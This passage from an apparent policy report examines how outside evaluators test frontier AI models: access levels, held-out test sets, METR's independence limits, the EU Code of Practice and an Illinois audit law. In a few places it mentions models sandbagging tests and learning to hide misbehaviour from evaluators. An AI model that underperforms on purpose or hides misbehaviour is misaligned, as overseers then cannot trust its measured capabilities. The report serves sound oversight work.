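In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, published *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* is narrower than OpenAI's playbook, covering only automated tests in which a program or a language model grades the answers. It excludes red teaming, uplift trials and the interpretation of results. Evaluators can therefore use it to produce a sound score, but it gives no rule for turning that score into a verdict.

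Its main principle is that evaluators should judge every model with the same criteria and graders but may vary the elicitation, because a prompt that suits one model may be bad for another. OpenAI similarly allows a harness to fit the model when the claim is about capability. OpenAI's document concentrates on long tasks with tools, while the network's gives more detail on keeping elicitation separate from the final test.

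The network recommends dividing the questions into three sets that don't overlap. Evaluators explore the model's behavior on two to five questions, tune their prompts on 70–80% of the questions, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

This protects against exaggerated scores but leaves fewer questions for the final test. A set of 100 questions might leave 20. If the model gets none of them right, the upper bound on its success rate is 13.9%, which is too high to rule out a 10% success rate. The network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the number of questions in each set matters more. Evaluators who want to rule out a capability should start with the number of final questions they need.

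The guidance also allows evaluators to revise a scoring guide after seeing early answers, since the guide may not cover everything a model produces. They should document each change and its effect on the results, and finish revising before they open the final set, to keep revisions from becoming a way to adjust the score.

Evaluators should check model graders against human judgments, keep the graders' logs, and read failed runs. None of this requires different people to do the elicitation and the grading. The network separates the data and fixes the scoring method rather than assigning the two roles to different people, which is cheaper and prevents some of the same errors. But doubtful cases still need human judgment, and they are more common in long tasks with tools. For those tasks, the network refers readers to METR's protocol and other guidance.

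### How much access outsiders need

Independence is of little use to evaluators who don't have enough access to form a judgment. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators, with each higher level including the access below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Query it, including a version trained without refusals; read its unedited reasoning; turn filters off | Brief statements, for example on whether any results conflict | At least 20 business days |
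| Access Level 2 | Fine-tune it on any data; change how it selects words; see the probability of each token | Detailed description of methods | At least 20 business days |
| Access Level 3 | Inspect and change its internal activity; design new training objectives | Full reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

More access should make evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous capability. At Level 1, they can read the model's reasoning, which can show whether it refused or didn't know the answer. At Level 2, they can calculate how likely a model is to give a certain answer instead of sampling it many times, so they get more precise results from the same number of runs. They can also fine-tune the model. In the British blind test, fine-tuning exposed the model that was sandbagging broadly. Level 3 adds techniques such as looking for signs of deception inside the model.

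The levels also affect which of the five arrangements are possible. A second team can try its own prompts and harness at Level 1, but it needs Level 2 to train the model. An outside reviewer checking how a developer's staff graded their own runs needs the transcripts, which come only at Level 3. Sharing transcripts doesn't require giving access to the model's internal activity, so a developer could provide them at a lower level. Charnock and colleagues allow for this by letting companies offer different levels for the model, the information and the time.

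With greater access, outsiders could use token probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and full transcripts may contain hazardous biology or ways around the safeguards. Developers also need staff to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with expiring accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, and that Level 2 is already feasible. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried Level 3 access to the internal activity of a closed commercial model. They based their levels on public information, which may not cover everything companies already provide.

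Longer testing gives the developer more time to change the model, so after 20 business days the version the outsiders tested may differ from the one the company releases. AISI was considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it considered the definition of "similar" an open question.

Time also affects which models get a thorough test. AISI's early plan had three tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, and concerning or surprising results would trigger one to two weeks of closer work with better elicitation, then possibly several weeks with experts. This plan follows up warning signs efficiently, but if the automated tests elicit too little, a dangerous model may produce an unremarkable score and never reach the next tier. AISI recognized that its quick tests might miss capabilities. Sending a few models with unremarkable scores to the more thorough tests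 would show how often that happens.

### The limits METR stated on its independence

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement. As with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still supports such arrangements because they let developers and evaluators try out methods without the friction of formal oversight.

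When a developer can block an evaluator's conclusions, the evaluator's silence is hard to interpret. If METR had published nothing alarming about a model, readers couldn't have known whether it had found nothing alarming or had been unable to publish what it found. METR disclosed the terms, which helps readers of this post, but other evaluators may not be willing or allowed to do the same. A contract could limit the developer's review to specific technical secrets and let the evaluator publish its verdict regardless.

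METR also thinks testing before release can't settle its worry about models that learn to hide misbehavior, because settling it would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### What laws and pledges require

The EU's rules come closest to requiring a second team. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to having both their own staff and qualified independent outsiders evaluate their models. The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with obligations under the EU's AI Act. The outside evaluations have to meet the same standards as the internal ones, including elicitation at least as good as relevant attackers could manage, so the outsiders have to test the model and not just review the developer's results.

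Signatories must give outside evaluators adequate time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. Signatories must also provide enough engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that would make a model look weaker than it is. They may not store or analyze the evaluators' test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test or prepare a reply to the results in advance.

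Two exceptions limit this commitment. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it can't find qualified ones after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

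The Code doesn't require separate grading. It mentions blinding and reporting how often graders agree only as examples of how a company might show that its results are accurate. An outside team that does both the elicitation and the grading would satisfy the Code. The Code's definition of independence is fairly strict, since evaluators must not depend on the company financially or operationally and must be free from its control when they reach their conclusions. That freedom may not include the right to publish those conclusions, so it is unclear whether an agreement like METR's with OpenAI would qualify.

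According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) will require annual independent audits of large AI developers, which neither California nor New York requires. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

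The auditors' independence is better protected than that of most evaluators. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that an auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond a fee that can't depend on the result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that developers must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. Auditors also need technical expertise in AI safety and must assess the developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

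But the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which isn't the same as testing the model. DLA Piper (2026) says the audit covers the section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If a developer promised separate graders in its framework, an auditor could check whether it had used them. If it promised only that "our staff will test the model", it could pass the audit even if it used one team and a poor harness and the model scored low.

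Under the Illinois bill SB 315, the framework must address third-party evaluations, according to the summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Developers' transparency reports must also state how far outside evaluators were involved, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This would let readers see when a company had used no outside evaluators, but the duty to disclose their involvement does not require companies to separate the two roles.

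The 2026 pledges on embedded evaluators are mainly about access. Anthropic plans to give these evaluators employee-level access, which could provide the transcripts and knowledge of the elicitation that outside graders usually lack, as METR's 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data suggest. But access doesn't determine whether an embedded evaluator grades a doubtful run, reviews someone else's grade or only watches. People who work inside a company for months may also come to share its assumptions, so the terms need to protect their right to disagree and to publish their reasons.
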